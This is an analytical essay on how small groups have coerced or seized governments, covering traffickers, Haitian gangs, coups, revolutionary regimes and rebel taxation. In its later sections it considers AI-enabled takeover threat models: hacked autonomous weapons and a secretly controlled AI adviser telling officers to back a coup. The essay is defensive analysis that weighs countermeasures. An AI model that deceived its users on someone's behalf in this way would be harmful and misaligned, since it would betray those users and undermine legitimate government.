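Colombia's drug traffickers got much further. In the 1980s they feared extradition to the United States above all, because they could bribe or frighten Colombian judges and guards but not American ones. Pablo Escobar of the Medellín cartel and his allies, who called themselves the Extraditables, set out to make extradition impossible.

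The political scientist Benjamin Lessing uses the term "violent lobbying" for violence that aims to change a law or policy. He distinguishes it from violent corruption, in which criminals threaten police officers and judges to make them take bribes and leave the business alone. *Logics of Violence in Criminal War* (2015) argues that criminal groups fight states to constrain them, while rebels fight to replace them. A trafficker, for example, wants a state that keeps the roads open but does not interfere with his business.

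The campaign repeatedly backfired. After gunmen killed the justice minister, Rodrigo Lara Bonilla, in 1984, President Belisario Betancur dropped his opposition to extradition. Colombia's Supreme Court invalidated the law behind the extradition treaty in 1987, after traffickers murdered several judges. But when gunmen killed Luis Carlos Galán, the favourite to become the next president, in August 1989, the government brought extradition back by emergency decree. The traffickers responded with a bombing campaign, in which they destroyed an airliner with 107 people on board.

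President César Gaviria, who took office in 1990, offered traffickers who surrendered and confessed shorter sentences and trial in Colombia. The Extraditables kidnapped well-known journalists to get better terms. In June 1991 the assembly writing a new constitution banned the extradition of native-born Colombians, and Escobar surrendered the same day to a prison built largely as he wished.

The Colombian drug traffickers' campaign against extradition is one of the best examples of a violent group changing a country's constitution. Conditions favoured the traffickers, because many Colombians already disliked extraditing citizens and the government therefore gave up little by complying. The traffickers' promise to stop the violence was also fairly believable, since they wanted to get back to business. Besides using violence, they had spent heavily on bribes.

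But Escobar did not keep what he had won. He escaped in July 1992 when the government tried to move him to another prison, and the police killed him in December 1993. The ban on extradition lasted more than six years, until Congress restored extradition in December 1997, and the people who benefited most were his rivals and successors. The Extraditables never controlled the budget, the army or any policy apart from the one they were fighting over.

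### Port-au-Prince

Haiti's gangs forced out a head of government and still hold much of the capital. On 29 February 2024, while Prime Minister Ariel Henry was in Kenya arranging for a foreign police force, the gangs launched coordinated attacks on police stations, prisons and the airport. Jimmy Chérizier, a former police officer and the best-known gang leader, demanded Henry's resignation. Henry could not fly home, and on 11 March he announced that he would resign.

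The gangs made it impossible for Prime Minister Henry to govern, but he was also unelected, had little support at home, and was under pressure from the United States and Haiti's Caribbean neighbours to hand over power. Those governments then helped to design the transitional council that replaced him. The gang leader Chérizier wanted a part in the talks, but the seats went to political parties and civil society groups, so the gangs helped force Henry out without gaining a say in who succeeded him.

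Haiti's main gang coalition, Viv Ansanm, unites two alliances that fought each other for years. It has between 12,000 and 20,000 members, about 3,000 of them heavily armed, according to International Crisis Group estimates in ABC Color's *Cinco fuerzas nacionales y extranjeras enfrentan a las bandas armadas en Haití* (2026). The coalition is therefore not a small group, although some of its member gangs may have only a few hundred people. Its opponents are weak. The country has about 13,000 police officers and 1,400 soldiers, and in October 2026 the UN-authorised Gang Suppression Force had 2,181 of its planned 5,500 members.

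*Haiti Security and Crime Explained 2026* (Mendoza, 2026) reports that the gangs still held large parts of Port-au-Prince and areas outside it in late November 2026. The UN's human rights office counted at least 4,595 people killed in armed violence in the first ten months of the year, according to Infobae's *La violencia de las pandillas dejó más de 4,500 muertos en Haití* (2026). Haitian security forces were responsible for at least 514 deaths in their operations between July and September.

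The gangs are now under heavier attack. El Salvador sent more than 2,000 soldiers after four of its troops disappeared in an ambush on 18 October, and they have retaken the national stadium and the electricity company's headquarters, according to NTN24's *Operaciones en Haití entran en una “nueva fase” para desmantelar bastiones criminales*. The police reported killing at least 54 suspected gang members in the Martissant district on 19 and 20 November. Nearly all the reported results come from the forces themselves, and the police had not said which areas they had recovered, according to The Rio Times' *Haiti Gang Raids Widen Beyond Martissant* (2026).

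Martissant is the strongest evidence that small groups can rule. Gangs took the district in June 2021 and cut the road to the south of the country. They were still there more than five years later, after a Kenyan-led police mission had come and gone. This arguably meets the working measure of lasting control, but only over a district, and the current offensive may end it. It also happened in a state that could not police its own capital. Some of the gangs also run parts of daily life in their areas, but whether that amounts to government is a question for the wider record of rebel rule.

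The gangs may be trying to turn this local power into office. Haiti set new election dates in early November (Coto 2026, *Haiti announces new election dates as 2,000 Salvadoran troops help fight gangs*). According to the UN, the leader of a gang in the Cité Soleil district allegedly drew up a list of candidates for municipal posts, and gunmen killed two residents who had denounced the plan. If such candidates won, officials with legal authority would answer to the gang, which it had not achieved by force.

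### Drones in Mexico

Mexican cartels' use of drones shows how quickly armed groups can adopt a new way to cause small-scale harm. The cartels carried out 5 drone attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* cites these figures from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. If the second half of 2023 matched the first, the number of attacks roughly doubled each year from 2021 to 2023.

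These figures count attacks, not what the cartels gained from them. The growth in attacks is also poor evidence about AI, since Kempkey and colleagues conclude that human skill, not knowledge of AI, has spread between conflicts so far. Some cartel operatives reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly drones, but the attacks were already increasing before those reports appeared. The cartels had money, territory and thousands of members before they had drones. Drones let them attack a police post or a village repeatedly at little risk to themselves, which makes drones more useful for intimidation than a weapon they could use only once.

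### What these groups hold

Traffickers and gangs have won rule over particular places, freedom from arrest, and a veto over certain policies or politicians. They won most of this by demanding that the state not do something, such as extradite them or send police into a district. This is close to deterrence, and the state can comply by doing nothing, often without admitting it. Making a government do something new every month is much harder. None of these groups has dictated a national budget, commanded the army or chosen the head of government.

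Traffickers usually don't want to govern. They need the state to leave their business alone, so the power to block government action may be enough. A group with a political aim, such as a religious state or a revolution, needs the government to keep acting against the wishes of the government's own supporters. The success of traffickers is therefore fairly weak evidence of what such a group could achieve through threats.

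### How AI could change the threat

AI could help a small group with the hardest part of blackmail for it, causing harm repeatedly while staying out of reach. Cyberattacks and drones both allow this, and AI may reduce the number of skilled people they require, as it seems to have done for some tasks in existing armed groups. A government that had seen a few such attacks would readily believe that more could follow. A new capability might also have the advantage of surprise that Downes and Glaser describe, at least the first time a group used it.

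Software might also make a threat harder to call off. Schelling's ideal compellent action cannot be stopped by the person who started it, but ends by itself as soon as the other side complies. People rarely manage this, because they can lose their nerve or go to prison. An automated attack could in principle continue after the police had arrested everyone behind it. But the government would have to trust the software to stop once it complied, and it would have little reason to trust a system that nobody controls.

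The longer a group has to stay hidden, the more likely the police are to find it. If they had a 20 percent chance of finding it each year, it would have about a one in three chance of staying free for five years. At 40 percent, its chance would be about one in 13. Every new demand gives investigators another message to trace, and the same advances in AI help them analyse it. A group that holds territory doesn't need to hide, but it gives the state something to attack. In November 2026 Haiti's police used drones carrying explosives in Martissant, and a drone strike killed a gang leader in Cité Soleil.

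AI could also make threats less believable. Anyone can now produce a convincing video of a weapon that does not exist, so a government that receives hundreds of threats has more reason to doubt each one. A group with a real capability would have to prove it by using it, which brings back the problem of the single large bomb.

The spread of a capability would hurt blackmailers as well. If only one group can carry out a threat, a government that gives in may gain some safety. If 20 groups have the same open-weight model and the same abilities, giving in to one leaves 19 others who have just seen that threats work. In the inequality, q moves closer to p, and the government has less reason to give in to any of them, however much damage each group could do.

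## How have small groups seized governments?

Coups are the main way small groups have taken over whole countries, sometimes within a day. In August 2020 five colonels overthrew Mali's president, Ibrahim Boubacar Keïta, according to Modern Ghana's *Africa coups*. The colonels were insiders whose soldiers obeyed them, an advantage that five militants would not have had.

### How often coups succeed

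Researchers often rely on a list of coups that the political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne introduced in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011) and still update. The list includes only illegal and open attempts by soldiers or other elites within the state to unseat the sitting leader, so victories by outsiders count as insurgencies instead. An attempt counts as successful if the plotters or their agents hold power for at least seven days.

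Powell and Thyne's list contains more than 490 coup attempts since 1950, according to *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (Brewer, 2026), a Council on Foreign Relations guide for American officials. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a study of how leaders gain and keep power, reports 245 successes up to 2024, so about half of all attempts succeed. Powell and Thyne have since added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026 and announced substantial revisions, so the totals may change. Attempts are still rare in any one country, occurring in at most about 4 percent of country-years since 1950.

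Another count, the Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, lists 472 successful coups and 408 failed attempts between 1945 and early 2026, a success rate of 54 percent. It also lists 281 conspiracies that never became attempts, and including them lowers the rate to 41 percent. Even that rate probably overstates coups' chances of success, because officers who think their chances are poor may never begin, and some abandoned plots leave no record.

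Soldiers led most of the 474 coups between 1950 and 2020 in the *Coup leaders* dataset (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre, 2023), and civilians led only a small number. High-ranking officers were the largest group of leaders, but junior and middle-ranking soldiers led a substantial share.

### Which states are vulnerable

The strongest warning sign of a coup is an earlier one. Brewer explains that past coups make military intervention seem normal, and that leaders who fear another coup often make it more likely. They sideline powerful commanders, create rival security forces and rely on fewer and fewer loyalists, which gives the excluded officers a grievance.

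Coups also cluster by region. Between 1950 and 2000, 80 percent of countries in sub-Saharan Africa had at least one attempt, compared with 67 percent in Latin America and 50 percent in Asia, according to Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, as reported in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*. According to Sutton's (2016) review, also titled *Seizing Power*, Singh found that coups were possibly more likely in poor countries that were neither strongly democratic nor strongly authoritarian. An LSE student project, *Can we predict which countries are most at risk of a coup*, found that poverty alone predicted little, but rising poverty and military spending went with a much higher risk in countries between democracy and autocracy.

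Established democracies rarely have even a failed military coup. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) attributes this to soldiers' loyalty to democratic institutions and their expectation that other soldiers are loyal too. A general who distrusts the government is therefore unlikely to find enough officers willing to follow an illegal order.

Democracies are less secure against the leaders they elect. In a self-coup, a leader who came to office legally keeps power illegally, often by removing obstacles such as courts and legislatures one at a time. Davidson called Venezuela the best example in an interview with Daniel Filan, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. Venezuela had been a fairly healthy democracy for decades, but by 2020 most observers considered it authoritarian. Powell and Thyne's list of coups leaves out self-coups because nobody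 unseats the leader.

### Why soldiers join the winning side

Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions, even though the rest of the army could have crushed them. To explain why, Singh built a database of coup attempts worldwide from 1950 to 2000 and interviewed officers from both sides of seven attempts in Ghana.

Singh describes a coup as a coordination game, in which each person has a reason to do whatever the others are doing. He rejects the ideas that it is a battle, which the stronger or more skilful side wins, or a kind of election, in which officers back the side they agree with. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) reports that most of the Ghanaian officers told Singh their political beliefs had little to do with their choice. They were thinking of their own interests and their soldiers' safety, so they wanted to be on the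 winning side. This may be partly hindsight, since an officer who backed a failed plot has good reason to deny any political motive.

Plotters therefore try to make their victory look settled before it is, which Singh calls "making a fact". In WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumers Handbook*, he sums up the plotters' announcement as "we have already succeeded". If enough officers believe this, they stop resisting and the coup succeeds. Officers' reluctance to fight for a lost cause also helps explain why coups often kill few people.

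Beliefs about which side soldiers will support can also save a government. In August 1991 senior Soviet officials and generals tried to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev. They had much more force than the supporters of Boris Yeltsin, Russia's elected president, but Singh argues that Yeltsin's camp won by convincing the army and the public that soldiers were deserting the plotters in great numbers. The plotters came to doubt that their troops would obey them, cancelled an attack on the parliament and soon gave up.

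High rank makes a coup leader's claim of victory easier to believe. *The Turkish Military in Politics, and the Attempted Coup* cites Singh's finding that almost 70 percent of coups from the top of the armed forces succeeded, compared with just over 40 percent of those from the middle ranks and under 30 percent of those from the bottom.

### How a tenth of an army can win

Suppose an army has 100 units, and each unit's commander must back either the government or the plotters. A commander gets 10 points for ending up on the winning side and none for ending up on the losing side. Commanders outside the plot prefer the government and get 2 extra points for backing it, whoever wins.

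| Commander's choice | Government wins | Plotters win |
|---|---|---|
| Back the government | 12 | 2 |
| Back the plotters | 0 | 10 |

In this game, each commander does best by backing the side they expect the others to back, so a failed coup and a successful one are both stable outcomes. If commanders expect one another to back the plotters, the coup succeeds even though most of them wanted it to fail.

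Let w be the probability, in a commander's view, that the plotters win. Backing the government is then worth 12(1 − w) + 2w, or 12 − 10w, and backing the plotters is worth 10w. The commander switches to the plotters when w rises above 0.6.

Suppose ten of the army's 100 commanders join the plot. If the other 90 could compare their views, they would discover that they all prefer the government, and the plotters would lose by 90 units to ten. But stating your loyalties during a coup is dangerous. Each of the 90 sees some units moving, hears that the rest of the army supports the coup, and notices that nobody objects. If this raises their estimate of w from 0.3 to 0.7, all 90 give in.

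The other 90 units don't have to join the plotters. If five units defend the government while 85 wait to see what happens, the ten plotting units outnumber their active opponents two to one. Davidson says a loyal tenth could be enough if everyone else does nothing.

If commanders value standing by the government at 8 points instead of 2, they switch only when w is above 0.9, and at 10 points or more they never switch. If they also know that their colleagues value loyalty this much, w starts out very low. Established democracies are roughly in this position.

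If fifty armed outsiders announced that they had taken power, they would begin with no military units. Commanders would have no reason to think their colleagues were obeying strangers, so w would stay close to zero and each commander would expect the others to resist. The outsiders could seize a building, but commanders would learn nothing from that about what the rest of the army would do. The outsiders might win over a general, but then the general's troops would decide the outcome, and the general would have little reason to hand over the government afterwards.

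### Where the theory falls short

Singh's statistical evidence is weaker than his interviews. Sutton points out that it depends on two links, one between rank and success and one between past and present success. The first link also fits the view of coups as battles, because senior officers command more troops. Seven of the eight cases Singh studied closely come from Ghana, so they may not represent coups elsewhere.

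Loyalty can also outweigh the wish to be on the winning side. In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, the political scientist Beth Rabinowitz discusses a 1967 coup attempt in Ghana that Singh presents as support for his theory. The plotters spread confusion and discouraged senior officers from resisting, but the attempt collapsed when middle-ranking officers loyal to the government arrested them.

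The historian Orbach makes a similar objection using two cases outside Singh's period. In July 1944 German officers tried to kill Adolf Hitler and take over the state. While nobody knew whether Hitler was alive, the plotters' assurance that the whole army had joined them influenced many officers. When the propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, announced on the radio that Hitler had survived, even earlier supporters began to desert the plotters. In February 1936 more than a thousand Japanese soldiers under junior officers occupied much of central Tokyo, and some undecided officers began to think the rebels would win. Then the emperor ordered the army to put down the revolt, and no one of importance could support it any longer. In both cases, beliefs about the likely winner influenced officers, but only within limits set by their loyalty to Hitler or the emperor.

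In the failed coup in Turkey in July 2016, the plotters took over the state broadcaster and announced their victory, but President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan was free and spoke to the nation through an aide's phone. Crowds surrounded the tanks, and the main opposition parties condemned the plotters. Singh had argued that street protests were unlikely to stop a coup. Orbach thinks this claim should be reconsidered in light of the Turkish case, and that plotters in a modern country can no longer control what everyone hears.

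Two recent attempts in Africa support Orbach's argument. In December 2025, soldiers in Benin announced that they had ousted President Patrice Talon, but the army was already regaining control. During the August 2026 attempt in Niger, state television went off the air for just over an hour, according to *Gunshots, Explosions Rock Presidential Palace, Airport in Failed Coup* (Ehigiator, 2026). The presidential guard held the palace and, with Russian help, retook the air base the mutineers had occupied.

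### From seven days to five years

In Powell and Thyne's data, a coup counts as successful if its leaders hold power for at least seven days. The working measure of lasting control requires them to hold power for five years and survive a serious challenge, and therefore far fewer than half of all coup attempts lead to it.

The ten successful African coups between August 2020 and November 2025 had varied results. In Burkina Faso, Paul-Henri Damiba took power in January 2022 and lost it to another officer, Ibrahim Traoré, eight months later. In Sudan, the generals who seized power together in October 2021 went to war with each other in April 2023. In Mali, Assimi Goïta, who led coups in 2020 and May 2021, was still in office in October 2026, according to allAfrica's *The Palace Guard Against the Trenches*. He has ruled for more than five years and survived a reported coup attempt in August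 2025, so he meets the working measure. Most of the other coups are too recent to judge. In an older case, Augusto Pinochet led Chile's 1973 coup and stayed in power until 1990.

Coup leaders are vulnerable to further coups, because officers who changed sides once can do so again. In allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026), the coup scholar Salah Ben Hammou describes an example. General Abdourahamane Tiani overthrew Niger's elected president in 2023, promising better security, but the jihadist insurgency grew worse. Junior officers and front-line soldiers were dying and had little say in how the army fought. In August 2026 some of them tried to overthrow Tiani. He survived with the help of the presidential guard, which he had commanded for 12 years before taking power, and some of the 200 to 300 Russian fighters based in the country.

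Even a united army may not be able to keep the power it seizes. Davidson gives the example of a military government in Ghana that faced discontent across so many parts of society that it handed power back to a more democratic government. The soldiers had taken control of the state, but they needed other people's cooperation for the country to function. Davidson thinks very powerful AI could help such a government stay in power by doing the work of the people who refuse to cooperate.

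### Would hacking reduce the number of plotters?

Smaller plots are easier to keep secret. If each conspirator has a 2 percent chance of giving the plan away, a plot of 50 stays secret about 36 percent of the time and a plot of 20 about 67 percent. A tool that let 20 people do the work of 50 would therefore help the plotters even if it added no force.

Forethought argues that AI could let people with far better hacking abilities than anyone else break into an army's autonomous weapons, disable some of them and use the rest to take power. Very few humans would have to agree to take part. This assumes that armed forces have widely deployed weapons that work without human operators, that the attackers have a large lead over the defenders, and that many of the weapons share the same flaws. Forethought thinks the weapons could share flaws if a single AI company's systems had designed most of them.

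In April 2025 Forethought judged that armies had not deployed autonomous systems widely enough for such a coup. AI's hacking abilities have since improved quickly. In 2026 Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos model from general release because it could find and exploit software flaws by itself. The company gave selected companies early access to repair their own systems. If defenders keep getting the best tools first, attackers will struggle to build the lead such a coup requires. Governments can also buy weapons from several suppliers, divide control of them among many officers and fit off-switches that do not depend on the AI.

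As long as humans do most of the fighting, hackers can disrupt an army but cannot command it. In the example of the 100 units, a cyberattack might keep the 90 loyal commanders from contacting one another. This would help plotters who already had ten units, but it would not give outsiders any.

If machines made up a large part of an army, outsiders would have a better chance of seizing power, because someone who hacked a weapon could control it without holding any rank. This is the most serious way AI could let people who command no troops stage a coup. But Forethought expects a few AI company executives and senior officials to have the strongest hacking abilities at first, which would give them the opportunity before any outside group and more time to prepare.

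### Could AI fake a victory?

AI could also help plotters persuade soldiers that a coup has already succeeded. Brewer warns that false information, which AI can improve and spread, can strengthen coup leaders within hours. Forethought describes two more ambitious versions. In one, someone hacks into military communications to make the coup's success seem inevitable. In the other, most officers rely on the same AI adviser, and whoever secretly controls it has every copy recommend supporting the coup at the same moment. A commander who checked with a colleague would hear the same advice and take it as confirmation.

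The idea fits Singh's theory well, since the deception would raise w directly. But it works only if officers have no trusted way to check the claim and the deception lasts until enough of them have acted on it. In the version with the AI adviser, the army must also have come to rely on a single system as its main source of judgement. Using several independent systems would remove that danger, as would requiring officers to confirm extraordinary orders in person.

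A leader who is alive and free can still spoil the deception, as Erdoğan did. AI may weaken this defence, because viewers now have reason to wonder whether a video of a president is real. It weakens the plotters' announcements for the same reason, and defenders can spread false claims too. In 1991 the people resisting the coup manipulated belief more successfully than the plotters did. Nobody knows which side would gain more from AI, but governments have established channels and familiar commanders, which probably become more valuable when people distrust what they see on screen.

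Confusion among commanders can help plotters who already control some military units. If 90 of 100 commanders are unsure what is happening and do nothing, plotters with the other ten on their side can take the capital. Outsiders control no units, so the same inaction would leave the government in power. They would have to deceive commanders into actively turning on the government, which is much harder than persuading them to wait.

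Even if outsiders managed this and the government fell, the soldiers would probably look for orders to a general they knew, as South Korea's army did after the head of intelligence killed President Park in 1979. A fake message might claim that such a general had endorsed the outsiders, but the general could tell the troops it was false.

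## Why have some armed movements kept power and others lost it?

Outsiders who cannot win over a country's army can still take power by raising their own. Several movements that did so began with fewer than a hundred people. Castro's in Cuba is the best known. Ahmed al-Sharaa, who became Syria's president in January 2025, has said he crossed from Iraq into Syria in 2011 with only six companions. Both men led thousands of fighters by the time they won.

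### Five attempts to rule

Estimates of an armed movement's strength are always rough, but the growth in these cases is too large to be an error of counting.

| Movement | At the start | On taking power | Outside support | Outside enemies | Time in power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castro's movement in Cuba | About 80 men in 1956 | Several thousand fighters | Soviet Union, after victory | United States | More than 60 years |
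| Taliban, first government | Perhaps 50 students in 1994 | More than 20,000 fighters | Pakistan | United States, from 2001 | 1996 to 2001 |
| Taliban, second government | Survivors of the first | At least 60,000 fighters | Pakistan, during the insurgency | None that invaded | Since August 2021 |
| Islamic State in Iraq and Syria | Perhaps 1,000 fighters in 2010 | At least 20,000 within months | Foreign volunteers, but no state | A coalition of more than 70 countries | 2014 to 2019 |
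| Hayat Tahrir al-Sham in Syria | Seven men in 2011 | Perhaps 30,000, with allied groups | Turkey | Israel | Since December 2024 |

Most of Castro's men were dead, captured or lost within days of landing, and only about twenty regrouped in the mountains. They survived because peasants fed and guided them, and because Castro's organisation in the towns, the 26th of July Movement, sent recruits, weapons and money. His programme was broad enough to attract people who later opposed him. He promised elections, a return to the constitution of 1940 and land for tenant farmers, and in July 1958 most of the opposition signed a pact with him. The rebels ran schools, clinics and courts in the areas they held, and taxed the sugar trade. The United States had stopped arming Batista that March, and many of Batista's soldiers were unwilling to die for him.

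The Taliban began as a group of religious students led by Mullah Omar, a village cleric near Kandahar. They promised to end robbery and extortion by local warlords, and merchants who wanted safe roads helped fund them. Pakistan gave them money and supplies, and thousands of students from religious schools across the border joined. Their first government ran harsh courts and made the roads safer, but left much of the country's food and medical care to foreign aid agencies. It also sheltered al-Qaeda, and after the attacks of September 2001 it refused to hand over Osama bin Laden.

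After their defeat, the Taliban rebuilt as an insurgency. They appointed shadow governors in almost every province, taxed farms and lorries, and ran courts that settled land disputes faster than the official ones and with fewer bribes. In 2020 the United States agreed to leave, and the next summer many Afghan garrisons surrendered under deals that local elders had arranged. The Taliban took the Panjshir valley, where the last organised resistance had gathered, within weeks of entering Kabul. Their second government passed five years in office in August 2026, so it meets the working measure of lasting control, although it has not yet faced an attack as severe as the American one that ended the first.

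The two Taliban governments had similar programmes and some of the same leaders. The clearest difference was the outside enemy. The United States, which had the world's strongest military, had an urgent reason to remove the Taliban after the September 11 attacks in 2001, but it was withdrawing its troops when they retook power in 2021.

Islamic State took Mosul, a city of well over a million people, with an attacking force of perhaps 1,500. Of these movements, it came closest to seizing something very large with a small group. But the attackers had thousands of comrades in Syria, secret members inside the city, and Sunni Arab allies who hated the government in Baghdad. Once in control, Islamic State ran courts, inspected markets, collected rubbish and levied taxes. It also kept many Iraqi officials in their jobs, and until mid-2015 Baghdad continued to pay their salaries, which Islamic State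 taxed. It killed and enslaved religious minorities, murdered foreign hostages on camera and claimed authority over all Muslims. Governments that agreed on little else joined the war against it, and it lost its last village in March 2019.

Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS) had the same origins as Islamic State but made nearly the opposite choices about enemies. Under Ahmed al-Sharaa, the group broke with Islamic State in 2013 and with al-Qaeda in 2016. It then defeated its rivals in Idlib, a province in north-west Syria, and from 2017 a civilian administration under its control governed about three million people there. HTS taxed trade across the Turkish border, and Turkish troops in the province discouraged President Bashar al-Assad from attacking. When HTS and its allies advanced in November 2024, Assad's protectors, Russia, Iran and Hezbollah, were weakened or busy elsewhere, and Damascus fell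 in less than two weeks.

The new rulers have since gained diplomatic recognition and relief from American sanctions, and they absorbed most of the Kurdish-held north-east in early 2026. In March 2025, after fighters loyal to Assad attacked government forces, those forces and allied militias killed many hundreds of civilians from the Alawite minority. As of December 2026, the government is two years old, so it cannot yet meet the five-year measure.

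Differences in public services do not explain which of these movements kept power. Islamic State administered its territory more thoroughly than the first Taliban government did, but lost it sooner. The number and strength of a movement's enemies fit the outcomes better, and its programme helped create those enemies. Five cases cannot establish a rule, however, and larger comparisons bring in other causes.

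### Regimes born in revolution

In "A Theory of Revolutionary Durability", the opening chapter of *Revolution and Dictatorship* (2022), Levitsky and Way examined 355 dictatorships since 1900 and identified 20 that came out of a social revolution. They define this as a mass movement from outside the state overthrowing the government by force, the old state collapsing, and the new rulers trying to transform society. The 20 include Cuba and the first Taliban government.

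An estimated 71 percent of these revolutionary regimes lasted at least thirty years, compared with 19 percent of other dictatorships. In any given year, they were about a fifth as likely to collapse. The difference remained when the researchers allowed for wealth, economic growth, oil and the type of dictatorship. The analysis first appeared in *Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability* (Lachapelle, Levitsky and colleagues, 2020). *Revolutions and lasting change* (The World, 2020) puts the average time in power at nearly 40 years for revolutionary dictatorships and 15 for the rest. Of the 20 regimes on the list, 17 lasted at least five years, though the first Taliban government only just did. Keeping power after taking it, the last of the four steps to durable control, has therefore usually been the easiest step for these movements.

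These revolutionary movements did not start out strong. In October 1917 the Bolsheviks had almost no forces outside Russia's main cities, and Castro ruled for six years before he had a governing party. Levitsky and Way quote the political scientist George Pettee, who wrote that victorious revolutionaries enter power "like fearful children, exploring an empty house". The revolutionaries then made dangerous enemies by seizing property, attacking religious or social customs, or trying to export their revolution. Civil or foreign war followed 17 of the 20 revolutions.

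Levitsky and Way argue that these wars made the regimes that survived them hard to overthrow. A common threat kept the leaders from splitting. The revolutionaries built new armies and police forces staffed with their own veterans, and they used war as an excuse to destroy landowners, rival parties and other groups that could have organised opposition. Under threat of American invasion, Cuba's army grew from 5,000 soldiers to 300,000. Only two of the 20 regimes, Bolivia's and Guinea-Bissau's, fell to their own soldiers.

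The same radicalism destroyed four of the regimes. Finland's and Hungary's revolutionary governments, the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia and the first Taliban government all lost wars that they had helped to provoke. Levitsky and Way point out that all four ruled small states exposed to foreign intervention. In Algeria, Bolivia and Guinea-Bissau, the revolutionaries compromised to avoid a war, and ended up with weaker armies and more internal revolts. Levitsky and Way think leaders often chose between these courses because of ideology, since people who are certain of eventual victory will accept risks that an opportunist would avoid.

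Something else may have caused both the revolutions and the long rule that followed. Levitsky and Way doubt it, because revolutions happen in weak or collapsing states, where ruling should be harder. A more serious limit for studying small groups is that their definition of revolution requires a mass movement, so the figures cannot show how fifty people would fare. They also leave out every movement that lost its war, so the regimes included had already shown unusual discipline or support by the time they took power.

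Meng and Paine (2022), in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, found a similar pattern among victorious rebels, whether or not they had carried out a social revolution. In African data from 1960 to 2017, governments founded by these rebels seldom broke down and faced fewer coups than other dictatorships. Of the rebel regimes founded after independence, 78 percent were still in power. Meng and Paine think trust between commanders explains this. A long war forces a rebel leader to give real authority to other commanders, and by the time they win, they have had years to learn whether they can rely on each other's promises. Many dictators are afraid to appoint a strong defence minister, who might overthrow them, but rebel rulers more often fill the post, usually with a senior veteran of the rebellion.

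Officers who take power in a coup often lack this shared history, which may be one reason they remain so vulnerable to the next coup. A small group that won quickly with the help of AI might lack it too. Levitsky and Way cite the political scientist Samuel Huntington's older argument that ruling parties usually "withered" if they had won power without a major struggle. A group that wins quickly can still keep power, as in Russia and Cuba, where most of the fighting, or the threat of it, came afterwards. But an AI-assisted group in that position would have to build an army while under attack.

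Some rebels fail even after winning a long war. South Sudan's former rebels took office at independence in 2011 and were fighting one another by the end of 2013. According to *From Rebelling to Ruling*, a study of Africa, victorious rebels' ability to capture the state depends on how power was divided among rebel organisations before they won and on each organisation's communal make-up.

### Taxes or loot

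The economist Mancur Olson's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) gives the best-known explanation of why so many armed groups that could simply rob people also provide courts and wells. A roving bandit takes everything and moves on, so people who expect such bandits produce little that anyone could steal. A bandit who settles in one place and keeps the others out can take a regular share instead. People then have a reason to plant and trade, and the bandit gains by protecting them, even if he feels no goodwill toward them.

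Moderate taxation makes sense for an armed group only if it expects to stay. Suppose a district produces 100 units a year when farmers can keep most of the crop. A group that takes 90 percent gets 90 units in the first year, but then farmers flee or stop planting, output falls to 10 units, and the group gets 9 a year. A group that takes 25 percent gets 25 units every year. After five years the first group has taken 126 units and the second 125, and in the sixth year the second group moves ahead.

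If the group has a probability *s* of still holding the district from one year to the next, its expected income is:

Taxation: 25 / (1 − s)

Plunder: 90 + 9s / (1 − s)

Taxation is better for the group only if *s*, its chance of holding on for another year, is above about 0.8. A group that thinks its chance is 70 percent does better to steal everything now. Military pressure can therefore make a group treat civilians worse, and anything that makes its hold more secure, including better defences, gives it a reason to treat them somewhat better.

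Ana Arjona reached a similar conclusion in *Rebelocracy* (2016), based on fieldwork in Colombian communities. Guerrillas and paramilitaries who expected to stay usually made rules and kept to them, while those under pressure from rivals, or unable to discipline their members, often brought disorder. She also found that residents affected how armed groups ruled. Where a community already had trusted, effective local authorities, it could resist together, and the armed group often settled for controlling security and collecting taxes. Where local institutions were poor, the group could offer to replace them and come to govern much of daily life.

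Zachariah Mampilly's *Rebel Rulers* (2011) compares three rebel administrations. The Tamil Tigers had police, courts and a tax service, but the Sri Lankan state went on paying for teachers and doctors in Tiger territory. The southern Sudanese rebels built a more uneven administration. The RCD, a Congolese rebel group, gained territory through force and the backing of Rwanda's army, but these didn't persuade people to cooperate with it. It failed to create an administration that worked, partly because many people in eastern Congo saw it as an agent of a foreign power.

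Olson's bandit provides services because they are profitable. In *Governing for Revolution* (2021), Megan Stewart studied rebels who took on projects that lost them support, such as redistributing land or changing the position of women. She argues that movements with the most ambitious aims tended to copy the Chinese Communists, who had governed this way during their own war. Such groups choose a form of government to suit their programme.

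### Two factions on Lake Chad

The two factions of Boko Haram resemble Olson's roving and stationary bandits. ISWAP broke with JAS in 2016, largely over the treatment of Muslim civilians. JAS regarded Muslims outside the group as apostates and robbed them, while ISWAP taxed them.

International Crisis Group's *Facing the Challenge of the Islamic State in West Africa Province* (2019) describes how ISWAP taxed people around Lake Chad and what it provided them. Herders reportedly paid a tax worth a thirtieth of their herd to graze by the lake in the dry season, and farmers there paid a tenth of their crops. In return, ISWAP suppressed cattle theft, judged land disputes, dug wells and provided some health care. A sack of maize cost 3,500 naira on the lake and 11,000 in Maiduguri, the state capital. Many residents found the taxes more predictable than the payments that Nigerian officials and soldiers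 had demanded. They had also seen ISWAP beat or kill people for fishing without permission or failing to pay taxes.

In early 2019 a Western security official estimated that ISWAP had 3,500 to 5,000 fighters and JAS had 1,500 to 2,000. In May 2021 ISWAP overran JAS's base in the Sambisa forest, and the JAS leader, Abubakar Shekau, killed himself. ISWAP, which governed while JAS plundered, seemed to have won.

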